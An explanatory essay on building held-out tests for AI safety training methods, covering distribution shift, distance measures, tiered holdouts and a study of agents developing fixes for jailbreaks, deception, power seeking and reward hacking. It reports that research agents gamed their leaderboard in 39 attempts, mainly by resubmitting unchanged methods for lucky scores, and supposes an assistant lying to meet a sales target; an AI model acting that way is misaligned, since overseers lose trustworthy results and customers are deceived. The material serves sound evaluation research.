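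Results on the probing shifts suggested otherwise. After training on ordinary instructions, the models often preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. After training on science questions, they still favoured correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, and even the best of seven training techniques scored near or below chance on 6 of them.

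The reward models' accuracy across the shifts correlated strongly (r = 0.7) with the accuracy of a crude rule: pick whichever response was more predictable to the original model. Clymer and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that the reward models had learned predictability itself as a shortcut. They suggest that features common in internet text may be easier for a model to learn, but they call their evidence for this weak.

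Someone designing a holdout can ask which features always accompanied the correct answer during development. In the jailbreak example, every role-play prompt in the development set contained a harmful request, and the recipe paired each one with a refusal, so a model could pass by learning to refuse all role-play. A holdout with new topics or new target models would not expose this if its role-play prompts were also all harmful. The team needs some harmless ones to test whether its homework helper would refuse a request such as rehearsing a scene from *Macbeth*.

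Even a little test data in the training set can spoil a holdout. In one test of sycophancy, replacing 1% of the training data (about 6 of 650 examples) with examples from the test task greatly raised accuracy. But a model trained on data in which the better response was shorter kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its examples showed the opposite. A team therefore can't assume that a few leaked test prompts are harmless, or that a few extra examples will fix a failure.

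### Changing one axis at a time

Many holdouts differ from the development set in several ways because a team took whatever other dataset was available. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) proposes a more deliberate method for self-driving car models that predict where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move. It divides an existing dataset in several ways instead of collecting new ones.

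Their method uses two functions. The characterisation function, c, gives each traffic scene a value on one axis, such as how dangerous the scene is for the car. The splitting function, f, uses those values to decide which scenes to withhold, for example the most dangerous 15%. The team develops on the remaining scenes and tests on the withheld ones. They can replace c to change the axis, or f to change which part of the axis they withhold, without changing the other function.

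A jailbreak team with a collection of conversations could let c count the messages in each one and let f withhold the longest 15%. To test short conversations instead, it would keep c and change f. To test unusually dangerous requests, it would change c to a rating of potential harm and again withhold the top 15%. The source and format of the data would stay the same in all three tests. This only works for conditions already in the data; the 600 single messages in the running example, for instance, contain no long conversations to withhold.

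Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks from about 45,000 scenes and compared them with a random split. With the random split, average errors on the test scenes were within about 1% of those on scenes like the training ones. The three benchmarks had larger effects, which depended on the measure.

| What the withheld scenes have in common | Change in error at the predicted end point | Change in predicted collisions |
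|---|---|---|
| Many irrelevant road users, which the researchers then removed | +21% | −22% |
| High danger to the car | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

The dangerous scenes caused the smallest increase in end-point error but the only increase in collisions. A team that reported only one of these measures could make the same shift look mild or serious, so teams should name the measure when they declare the shift.

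The first benchmark also shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. Its test scenes were unusually crowded, and the researchers had edited them by deleting the irrelevant road users, so we can't tell from the result how much each change contributed. Testing the crowded scenes unedited, and some ordinary scenes edited, would help separate the two effects. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the smaller differences could be due to luck in training.

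A split on one axis can also unintentionally shift another, as when the longest jailbreak conversations come from the most skilled attackers. Navarro and colleagues checked for one such side effect and found that their split by irrelevant road users left the number of relevant ones much the same. A jailbreak team could likewise compare the topics and writers of its long and short conversations before attributing a difference to length.

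### Is it the same failure?

The hardest axis to name is the failure itself. For example, an online shop's AI assistant could give a customer the same false sentence, that a phone is waterproof, for two different reasons. The shop may have set the assistant a sales target without mentioning lying, and the assistant lies to make the sale, or the shop may have instructed it to say that the phone is waterproof.

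Suppose a team develops an honesty recipe using only lies told on instruction, then holds out lies told under pressure to meet a target. The holdout could be a distant test of a recipe against lying, or it could test a problem the recipe was never meant to solve. There is good reason to treat the two kinds of lie as different failures, because a model that lies on instruction is obeying its operator, while a model that lies to meet a target is choosing a means that nobody requested. The recipe might teach the model to reject instructions to deceive, which would not help when there is no such instruction.

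For a test, the boundary should come from the team's written definition of failure. If graders can apply the development definition unchanged to the holdout and still judge it correctly, the holdout is a farther case of the same failure. The reason for the lie is then an axis of shift, with "instruction" as the development range and "pressure" as the holdout range. If the graders need a new definition, the holdout tests a different failure.

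Defining the failure as "the assistant tells a customer something that its product information contradicts" covers both lies about the phone, while "the assistant follows an instruction to deceive" covers only one. A team may choose either definition, but the narrower one supports only a claim about instructed lies, and the team shouldn't advertise the result as honesty. A definition can also be too broad to be useful. If failure means "any undesirable output", all failures count as the same kind, and the team would have to hold out examples of them all.

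Drawing the boundary by cause makes sense as a research goal, and some researchers would prefer it, since a recipe works by changing whatever produces the behaviour. But teams rarely know the causes in advance. Clymer and colleagues ran dozens of tests and still had only weak evidence about why their models failed. A team might instead infer the cause from the result, treating two failures as the same if one recipe fixes both. But then no holdout could ever count against the recipe, because the team could reclassify every failed test as a different failure.

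A shared definition doesn't guarantee that a method will transfer. The reward models trained on science questions always had the same task, which was to choose the response that followed the instruction. But they had apparently learned something narrower, such as preferring correct answers, and this showed only when an instruction asked for a wrong one. This is the closest evidence in GENIES to the problem of the two lies, but it concerns models that judge responses, so it can't settle whether training against instructed lies also reduces lies under pressure. A team would have to test that directly, ideally in both directions.

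### A declaration form

A team can record this in a table with one row per axis. The invented example below is for the method claim about the jailbreak recipe.

| Axis | Development range | Holdout range | Range claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | One family | Seven models from four other families | Current open chat models of any family |
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 1 to 14 billion | 1 to 30 billion |
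| Kind of jailbreak | Adversarial characters, role-play, rewording | Same three | Same three |
| Topic | Eight topics | Same eight | Same eight |
| Language and length | English, single messages | Same | Same |
| Writers of the requests | The team | The team | Anyone |
| Definition of failure | The model gives usable help with the request | Same | Same |
| Grader | One AI grader | Same grader | Any competent grader |
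| Harmless requests worded like jailbreaks | None | None | No claim |

Readers can check the form by comparing the last two columns. The team claims its recipe works up to 30 billion parameters but tested it only up to 14 billion, so it can either test a larger model or narrow the claim. The team also needs requests from outside writers, and people to grade a sample of the responses. For model family, the holdout can only sample the range claimed, so it matters which models the team tests and how many. Users can see from the last line that the recipe may cause unnecessary refusals.

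Many entries are "same", which is useful. A reader who wants to use the recipe in a Spanish product can see that the team neither tested nor claimed anything about Spanish. The team should fill in the last column before it sees the results, as with any statement of scope.

### What a list of axes leaves out

A form can only include differences that someone thought of. In GENIES, the predictability of the correct response mattered a great deal, but none of the eight categories covered it. Similarity to the model's original training text came close. In the sleep research, patients differed in ways that nobody had measured. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their three axes don't cover all the shifts a car may encounter.

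A team can reduce this risk by asking an outsider to look for differences between the two sets before the test, and by checking afterwards whether the failures have anything in common. A sample from real use also helps, because it contains the differences the team missed as well as the ones it listed.

A holdout can also differ in several ways at once, with effects that partly cancel out. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with cirrhosis, a severe liver disease. Its overall score was 0.815 (0.5 is chance) in the patients used to develop it, and 0.859 in a test on 28,670 US veterans. The veterans differed substantially in age, severity of disease and death rate, and 96% of them were men. The higher score is encouraging, but it can't show that each of these differences was harmless. It is also weak evidence about how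 the model would perform for women, because the sample included so few.

Testing every combination is rarely possible, since eight axes with two settings each already give 256. A form with one line per axis also may not show which combinations the team tried. In the jailbreak example, the table would look the same if all the models above 10 billion parameters came from a single family. The team should therefore attach a list of its seven test models with the family, size and result for each.

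## Measuring how far away a holdout is

According to its declaration form, the jailbreak team developed its recipe on a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 14 billion. Readers can't tell from the form whether that gap is large, or whether the team was right to write "same" in the row for topics. Map-makers and medical statisticians have found ways to measure such differences, as well as cases in which the measurements are misleading.

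### Matching the distances in the test to the distances in use

For each point on an ecological map, researchers can measure the distance to the nearest field site used in training. In cross-validation, they divide the sites into groups called folds and withhold one fold at a time, so they can also measure the distance from each withheld site to the nearest site in the other folds. If these distances are mostly shorter than those for the map points, the test is probably easier than the real task.

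Nearest-neighbour distance matching chooses the folds so that the two sets of distances agree. *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on a map of plant diversity in South America. The model predicts the number of plant species from climate and elevation. The survey sites lie in a few clusters, so with random folds the withheld sites had close neighbours in the training data.

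| Predictors in the model | Folds | Typical error (number of species) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | Random | 24.16 | 71% |
| All 11 | Matched | 33.34 | 47% |
| 5 selected | Random | 24.31 | 71% |
| 5 selected | Matched | 31.97 | 52% |

With the same sites and all 11 predictors, switching from random to matched folds raised the estimated error by 38%. The 11-predictor model and a smaller five-predictor model had almost the same error on random folds, but the smaller model had lower error on matched folds. That advantage is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the five predictors by their error on matched folds. Nobody knows the true error of this map, which Meyer and colleagues present only as a technical demonstration.

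Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe the procedure in detail. Let G_use(r) be the share of map points that have a training site within distance r, and let G_test(r) be the share of withheld sites that have one. The mismatch between the test and the map is

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr.

The program first checks whether the training sites are clustered compared with the map. If they are not, it uses random folds. If they are, it groups neighbouring sites into clusters in up to 100 different ways. For each grouping, it merges the clusters into folds and calculates W. It then keeps the folds with the smallest W.

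The same calculation works for conversations. In an invented example, a team trains a model to resist jailbreaks on eight conversations, with 1, 2, 5, 6, 21, 22, 25 and 26 user messages. A trial with real users produces eight more, with 8, 9, 10, 11, 17, 18, 29 and 30 messages. The one with 8 messages is 2 away from its nearest neighbour in the training data, which has 6. From smallest to largest, the eight distances are 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The team can divide its training conversations in several ways.

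| What the team withholds each time | Distances to the nearest remaining conversation | W |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| A pair of similar length, such as 5 and 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 |
| All the short ones or all the long ones | 15, 15, 16, 16, 19, 19, 20, 20 | 14 |

When the two lists have the same length, W is the average gap between corresponding distances after both lists are sorted. For single conversations, W is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/8, or 2.5. The team should therefore withhold pairs, since single conversations would make the test too easy and halves would make it much too hard.

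### What distance matching needs, and where it fails

A team needs a sample of real use, or at least a good description of it, before it can match distances. Linnenbrink and colleagues state that their method can't work when the prediction area is unknown before training, and that researchers may have to repeat the evaluation if the area changes. The team also needs a meaningful way to measure distance. Counting messages is easy, but to compare topic or wording the team would probably use embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts, and similar texts usually get similar numbers. However, two requests can have nearly the same embedding and still affect a model very differently.

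Matching the distance can also be impossible. If real users held conversations of 100 messages, the nearest training conversation would be 74 messages away, but no division of the eight conversations produces a distance above 25. The same problem arises in mapping when the whole prediction area lies outside the surveyed region. In their 2026 simulation of the Amazon basin, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that even matched folds gave an overly optimistic estimate in this case.

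Their remedy is to limit the claim to what they call the area of applicability, the part of the map that is at least as similar to the training data as the withheld sites were during the test. Compared with random folds, more distant folds usually produce lower accuracy that applies to a larger area. In the conversation example, withholding pairs tests distances of up to 4 messages. The team could report its result for conversations within 4 messages of one in the training data, which includes seven of the eight real conversations but not the one with 11.

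Distance matching also doesn't account for direction. The conversations with 10 and 30 messages are both 4 away from the training data, but they could carry quite different risks, because 10 falls in a gap between training lengths and 30 is longer than any of them.

Evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations, in which researchers know the true accuracy. In the 2024 paper's simulation of the Iberian Peninsula, W explained between 60% and 73% of the variation in how wrong the accuracy estimates were, but in a second simulation, covering Europe, it explained only 28%. The researchers suggest that distances in the predictors, such as climate, may matter as well as distances on the ground. Something similar is probably true of prompts, which differ in many ways besides conversation length.

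### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Distance matching works best when a team has one clear axis to measure. If the sets differ in many small ways, the team can instead train a classifier to guess whether an item came from the development set or the holdout. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the sets are close on everything it can detect.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose training a classifier to distinguish a medical prediction model's development patients from its test patients. They call this classifier a membership model. Its inputs include all the medical model's predictors and the patient's actual outcome. They score it with the c-statistic, the probability that it ranks a random development patient above a random test patient. Random guessing scores 0.5 and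 perfect separation scores 1.

Their example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They developed it on 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other groups. The last column shows, on the same scale, how well the medical model separated patients with a clot from those without, which was 0.79 in the development group.

| Test group | Membership model | Medical model |
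|---|---|---|
| 791 primary care patients | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 1,028 primary care patients | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 1,756 secondary care patients | 0.68 | 0.85 |

All three groups would count as external tests in most papers. But the 791 patients were almost indistinguishable from the development group, so their result is evidence of what Justice and colleagues call reproducibility. The other two groups were easier to distinguish from the development group, so good results there are evidence of transportability. The setting alone would have been a poor guide to distance, because one of the primary care groups was about as easy to distinguish from the development group as the secondary care group was.

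Debray and colleagues treat the two properties as ends of a scale, with no cut-off between them, and read the two scores together. If the membership model scores high and the medical model still does well, the medical model has passed a demanding test. If both do badly, the cause may be overfitting or an unmeasured difference. The medical model had a problem of this kind even in the nearest group. Its predicted risks were too high on average, since 16% of those patients had a clot, compared with 22% in the development data.

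*Transdiagnostic individualized clinically-based risk calculator for the automatic detection of individuals at-risk* tested a psychosis risk calculator on 2,430,333 US patients and, for the same reason, first compared them with the development group.

The jailbreak team could use a membership model to check its declaration form. It would train a classifier to tell its 600 development prompts from its 150 new ones, using most of each set for training and the rest for scoring. The form lists the two sets as the same on every axis, so the score should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.9, the sets differ in some way that the form doesn't list, and the team can look for the difference in the words or features that the classifier relied on.

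To report distance on a scale from 0 to 1, a team could use a formula in *A Kernel Measure of Dissimilarity between M Distributions* (2022):

η = (accuracy − accuracy of random guessing) / (1 − accuracy of random guessing).

Here the accuracy is that of a classifier that labels each item by its nearest neighbours. If the two sets are the same size, guessing is right half the time, so an accuracy of 80% gives η = 0.6.

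### Where the classifier misleads

The classifier may pick up differences that don't matter. For example, if the writers of the new prompts left out full stops, the classifier could separate the sets perfectly, even though punctuation might have no effect on refusals.

The c-statistic of a classifier trained to tell holdout prompts from development prompts can also be low when a rare difference matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of the holdout prompts offer the model a bribe, no development prompt does, and the sets are otherwise identical. A perfect classifier would recognise the bribes and guess on everything else, so its c-statistic would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. This is close to the 0.5 expected for identical sets, but the model might fail on every bribe.

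The score stops being informative at large distances. A classifier can tell English perfectly from either Spanish or Japanese, so both comparisons score 1. A membership model is therefore more useful for checking that a holdout is near than for ranking distant ones.

Debray and colleagues point out that the score depends heavily on which variables the membership model includes, and that this model can overfit. The membership model also normally needs every patient's data from both groups. Outsiders can approximate it from published averages and correlations, but this hides subtle differences. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers always to publish the mean and spread of the risks their model predicts, so that others can at least compare them. A safety team that can't release dangerous prompts could do the same with its filter's scores.

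### Distances between models

Embeddings and membership models compare prompts or patients. For a claim about a method, the team also needs to report how far its test models are from the model it used to develop the method. It can measure this distance in at least four simple ways.

| Measure | How to state it | What it needs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | As a ratio: 30 billion is 7.5 times 4 billion | A published size | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word |
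| Family | Same or different | A known ancestry | A developer can train its model on the outputs of another family |
| Release date | In months | Public dates | A small model released today may resemble a large one from last year |
| Capability index, which combines many benchmark scores | In points | Results for both models on comparable benchmarks | Models with equal scores may have had very different safety training |

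A capability gap can also be converted into months of progress, which is mainly useful for claims about future systems.

None of the four is a measure of how differently two models will respond to the recipe. A team can get somewhat closer by giving both untreated models the same prompts and counting how often one refuses and the other complies. Comparing only their overall refusal rates isn't enough, since two models that each refuse 60% of prompts could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 80% of them. But even close agreement before treatment doesn't guarantee that the same training will change both models in the same way.

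Adding these measures into one distance would be a mistake, because nobody knows how to weigh a new model family against, say, six months of progress. Matching is also difficult for a team that developed on a single target model, because it can't divide one model into folds and has to find other models to test.

### An error bound and its assumptions

A mathematical result would be more reassuring than a set of rough measures. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, prove one for maps. They start with a fixed prediction method, some validation points where they know the right answers, and the places where they want predictions. For each of those places, they average the method's errors at the k nearest validation points. Averaging over all the places gives an estimate, R̂, of the true average error, R. With a probability of at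 least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂| ≤ Lρ + Δ √(½ ln(2/δ)) ‖w‖.

- L is the smoothness constant. It is the most that the expected error can change per unit of distance.
- ρ is the largest distance from any place of use to its k-th nearest validation point.
- Δ is the largest possible error on one item, which is 1 if the model either fails or doesn't.
- δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, for example 0.05.
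- ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the validation points. It is small when many points share the weight and large when a few points dominate.

Suppose a team tests a model on conversations, and the failure rate can change by at most 2 percentage points for each extra message, so L = 0.02. Every real conversation has enough validation conversations within 5 messages, so Lρ = 0.10. If 400 validation conversations share the weight equally, ‖w‖ is 1/20, and the last term is 1 × 1.36 × 0.05, or about 0.07. The estimate is within 17 percentage points of the truth. Testing 1,600 conversations would halve the last term but would not reduce the 10 points from distance. If the real conversations were up to 20 messages away, distance alone would contribute 40 points.

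The distance in this bound is between the validation data and the place of use, and the bound doesn't include the development set. Moving a holdout farther from the development set therefore improves the estimate only if it also brings the holdout closer to the claimed use. For example, a Japanese test provides little support for a claim about Spanish.

Burt and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 sales of flats outside London and asked how well it would predict prices in London. The validation set had 31,484 sales outside London and 21,179 inside. Averaging the model's error over the whole validation set substantially underestimated its error in London, while the nearest-neighbour estimates did reasonably well. But when the task was to predict temperatures in five US cities, the plain average was typically slightly more accurate than the nearest-neighbour estimates, because it used all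 the weather stations and was less affected by noise.

The assumption that errors change gradually from place to place is often reasonable for maps but doubtful for language models, and jailbreaks are the clearest reason. Suppose a string of adversarial characters moves a request by 0.1 in embedding distance and raises the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 80%. L must then be at least 7.8. If the nearest validation prompt is 0.2 away, Lρ is at least 1.56. A bound that large is uninformative, because failure rates lie between 0 and 1 and can't differ by more than 1. Attackers also search for inputs where behaviour changes abruptly.

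A team can't establish smoothness by testing more prompts. Each pair of prompts gives a lower bound on L, but no number of pairs can rule out a steeper change elsewhere. Burt and colleagues acknowledge that L is usually unknown even for maps. They substitute 1 for L when choosing k, which gives a usable estimate but no numerical guarantee. They also say that their consistency results don't cover extrapolation far from the data.

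The assumption is even harder to defend for distances between models. The bound applies to one fixed prediction method, whereas a method claim is about applying a recipe to different models. Even if a team treats each model as a point on a map, a recipe might work at every size up to 14 billion parameters and fail at 30 billion because the larger model can decode disguised requests that the smaller ones can't.

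The bound is more useful as a guide to designing the test than as a guarantee. It shows that a larger sample can't compensate for a holdout in the wrong place. Smoothness is more plausible for some axes than others. For example, ordinary users' conversations may well become gradually riskier as they get longer, and the team can check this by measuring failures at several lengths.

### Distance and difficulty

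A lower score on a distant holdout doesn't prove that distance caused the drop, because the new items might be harder. Distant items can also be easy. The thrombosis model separated patients better in the two more distant groups than in its own development group, and Debray and colleagues had expected this because the patients' predicted risks were more spread out there.

If a team can sort its items into kinds, it can separate part of the effect arithmetically. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the development set and the holdout, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the error rates for each kind of item in those two sets. Then

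change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The part in brackets comes from a different mix of items, and the rest from different error rates on items of the same kind.

In an invented example, 80% of the messages seen by a harmful-message filter during development are short. The filter makes mistakes on 2% of short messages and 10% of long ones, so its overall error rate is 3.6%. In the holdout, only 30% of messages are short, and the filter makes mistakes on 2% of short messages and 16% of long ones, or 11.8% overall. With the development error rates and the holdout's mix of messages, the overall error rate would have been 7.6%. So 4 percentage points of the increase come from having more long messages, which were already harder, and the other 4.2 come from something else that changed about the long messages.

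This requires both sets to contain every kind of item, and distant holdouts often contain kinds that development lacked. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by using separate terms for rare and unseen examples, harder but familiar examples, and changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Text is another problem. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests applying such methods to embeddings or interpretable concepts, but acknowledges that analysing text directly needs more work.

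A more direct check is to tune a reference model on material from the holdout and measure its performance there. Medical statisticians do this by refitting their model to the new patients, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes, and Clymer and colleagues' target-tuned ceiling has the same purpose. Two cases in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* show why the reference matters. On the same scale as the c-statistic, a model from one population scored 0.575 in population G and 0.531 in population J. Both scores are low, but the outside model lost nothing in G, where a model developed in G also scored 0.575. A model developed in J scored 0.632 in J, so the outside model fell short of what could be learned there.

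Suppose the jailbreak team measures an attack success rate of 4% in development and 25% on a holdout with new kinds of attack. The team then reapplies the same recipe with some of the new attacks included in the training. If the success rate on the other new attacks falls only to 22%, they are hard for this recipe even when it has examples of them. If it falls to 5%, the recipe can handle them, but its original training didn't generalize to them. When the holdout is a new target model, the equivalent test is to retune the recipe's settings on that model.

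The reference helps the team decide what to fix, but a bad result still counts against a claim about the success rate. If the claim was that at most 5% of jailbreaks would succeed, a rate of 25% refutes it whether the attacks were distant or merely difficult, because users will face the same attacks either way. Judging a claim about how well a recipe transfers, however, depends partly on comparing the result with the reference.

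The team should split the holdout before the test, tune the reference on one part, and score both models on the other. Otherwise the reference will look too good and make the original recipe look worse than it is.

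## Building holdouts in tiers

A team that can measure how far a holdout lies from its development set can build several holdouts at increasing distances. Each distance is a tier, and the series is a holdout ladder. The team can then see roughly where its method stops working and which narrower claim it can still make.

### Arranging the tiers

Suppose the jailbreak team, which developed its recipe on one model with 4 billion parameters, narrows its method claim to model sizes it can test. It now claims that the recipe at least halves the success rate of the three kinds of jailbreak on current open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The team could build four tiers of holdouts, each with fresh prompts of the same kinds.

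| Tier | Target models | What changes | Widest claim that a pass supports | May it guide choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The development model | Prompts | The recipe works on this model | Yes, throughout development |
| 2 | Two models from the same family, with 1 and 14 billion parameters | Size | The recipe works across sizes in this family | Yes, to choose among a few finalists |
| 3 | A 4-billion-parameter model from a second family | Family | The recipe works on these two models | Yes, to choose among a few finalists |
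| 4 | Seven models from four further families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters | Size and family | The method claim | No; one use, after the team freezes the recipe |

One holdout is farther out than another if it is at least as far on every axis and farther on at least one. Tier 4 is the farthest by this rule, but tiers 2 and 3 can't be ranked against each other because each changes something the other doesn't. Tiers therefore may not form a single sequence, and when two can't be ranked, their numbers don't indicate which is farther out.

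Tier 2 changes only the model's size and tier 3 changes only its family, so if the recipe passes tier 2 and fails tier 3, the team should suspect the model family. The team still needs tier 4, because a recipe that works on a larger model and on a model from another family may fail when both change at once.

The team sets every pass mark before running any tests, and each mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the mark for a tier is a jailbreak success rate of at most 5%. If 6 of 150 jailbreaks succeed, the measured rate is 4%, but a model with a true rate of almost 8% would do that well about one time in 20. Even if no jailbreak succeeds, the team needs at least 59 prompts to rule out a true rate of 5% with 95% confidence. The team must also decide how many of the seven models in tier 4 have to pass. A recipe with a 90% chance of passing on each model has only a 48% chance of passing on all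 seven, if the results are independent.

Once a team uses Tier 4 results to improve the recipe, it needs new models to test the next version, so it makes sense to keep a few in reserve. The reserved models must also differ substantively from those used to develop the recipe. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, for example, Fernández Salguero (2026) concedes that the simulated economies in a "nominal holdout" came largely from the same families as the training economies.

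### Which tiers may guide selection

A team may use any tier below the top to make choices, provided it says so and stops treating that tier as a test of whatever it chose. If it picks a finalist using tier 2 and the finalist then fails tier 4, the team can't use the tier 2 score to support a narrower claim, because selection has inflated that score. To be able to test the narrower claim, the team can set aside some of the prompts and one of the models in tier 2 at the start and use them only in the final test.

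The rule for choosing among a method's versions is part of the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined algorithms designed to work on kinds of data absent from their training. Earlier papers were hard to compare fairly because they had used different datasets, model designs and selection criteria. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that such an algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for selecting among its versions. They compared nine algorithms on seven collections of datasets under three selection criteria. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the available data, performed as well as the best specialised algorithms when carefully implemented. A jailbreak recipe that comes with the advice "adjust the settings until it works" is similarly incomplete, because its users don't know which prompts they may adjust it on.

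Information can also leak into higher tiers without any choice by the team. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights, the values a model starts with from earlier training. For a language model, that training may have included the text of a public benchmark. The team can reduce the effect by comparing each treated model with the same model untreated, since both were pretrained on the same text.

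### Ten failures and their development benchmarks

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, has the most elaborate set of tiered holdouts in recent safety research. For each of ten alignment failures, five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a description of it without results, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive scores. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code.

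The scores came from three to five hill-climbing benchmarks per failure, so called because the agents tried to push the score steadily upwards. In the terms used here, they are the development set. For each benchmark, with scores running from 0 to 1, the evaluator calculated the share of safety headroom closed:

headroom closed = (trained score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

A method that raises a score from a baseline of 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the headroom to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the headroom closed across benchmarks, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero.

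In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters. The last column gives the best method's score on the development benchmarks.

| Failure | Held-out benchmark | What it changes | Target and larger model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | SYCON-Bench | Domain: new dataset, repeated pushback | Qwen 2B, Qwen 4B | 26% |
| Jailbreaks: helping with a harmful request wrapped in an attack | StrongREJECT | Domain: new kind of jailbreak, new grading | Phi 3.8B, Olmo 7B | 67% |
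| Prompt injection: obeying an instruction hidden in data or tool output | InjecAgent | Domain and format: an agent using tools | Qwen 2B, Qwen 4B | 79% |
| Power seeking: harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | Unseen games from MACHIAVELLI | Scenario | Llama 3B, Phi 14B | 41% |
| Deception: stating a known falsehood under pressure | DeceptionBench | Domain: new incentives to deceive | Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B | 82% |
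| Hallucination: making claims that a given source does not support | SummEdits | Domain: checking summaries | Llama 3B, Llama 8B | 40% |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape what the model writes | Two-person scenes | Format and domain: new occupations | Olmo 7B, Phi 14B | 60% |
| Privacy violation: revealing personal information improperly | Part of PrivaCI-Bench | Scenario: an unseen regulation, the EU's GDPR | Phi 3.8B, Phi 14B | 57% |
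| Reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Domain: text adventures | Qwen 2B, Qwen 4B | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing | SciQ | Domain: science questions | Olmo 7B, Phi 14B | 39% |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a target model with a suitable baseline, preferring the one with the most room to improve. The results therefore come from models that started with a marked problem, and a recipe may help less with a model that is already fairly safe.

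The study also shows why the exact form of a pass mark matters. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could catch only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. Anthropic states in its own summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is more than this check can establish. This form of pass mark is also easier to meet with a smaller test, whereas one that requires enough evidence to exclude a drop of, say, 3 points gives researchers a reason to use larger tests.

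### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks, with material from a different distribution. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure, so a benchmark of lies told on instruction would not have qualified, and the result supports no claim about such lies.

The ten held-out benchmarks belong to different tiers. For power seeking and privacy, the holdouts are unseen parts of a benchmark the agents were already optimizing for. Six others change the domain, usually by using a different dataset. For prompt injection and social bias, the format changes too, and an agent reading tool output is quite different from a model answering a single message. For jailbreaks, both the attack and the grading change. The method at the top of the leaderboard passed on all ten by beating the untrained model, a modest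 standard because a model can do that and still be unsafe. Passing on new games from a familiar collection also supports a narrower claim than passing in a new format.

The agents had no permission to read the held-out data, which was stored under a separate user account. But the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so the protection also depended on a monitor that read their code and rejected methods using benchmark data. A later check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Hidden tiers are a good defence against this, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another.

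For the two remaining tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on each leaderboard and kept the one with the highest held-out score. The held-out benchmark therefore gave an unbiased score for the leaderboard's top method but not for the method they kept. The bias is probably small. If three equally good methods each have a true score of 80% and the benchmark has 200 items, the best measured score will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

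Only the Petri audits were free of selection. For each failure, Chen and colleagues wrote a short brief asking an AI auditor to invent a new scenario that would draw out the same behaviour. For jailbreaks, the auditor would make a clearly harmful request inside a role-play, a hypothetical or some other disguise. A grader then scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and grader. The treated model was safer than the untrained one for almost every combination of failure and conversation length (one, three or five turns). Scenario, format and grader all changed at once, so a poor result would have been hard to explain. That is acceptable in a final test, because the team mainly needs to know whether the method works.

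The last tier was a larger target model. Chen and colleagues reran each chosen method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gains on the held-out benchmark persisted. They had used that benchmark to choose the method, so some of the luck in that choice could recur. The cleaner evidence comes from Petri, which they also ran on the larger models. The treated versions scored at or below the untrained ones.

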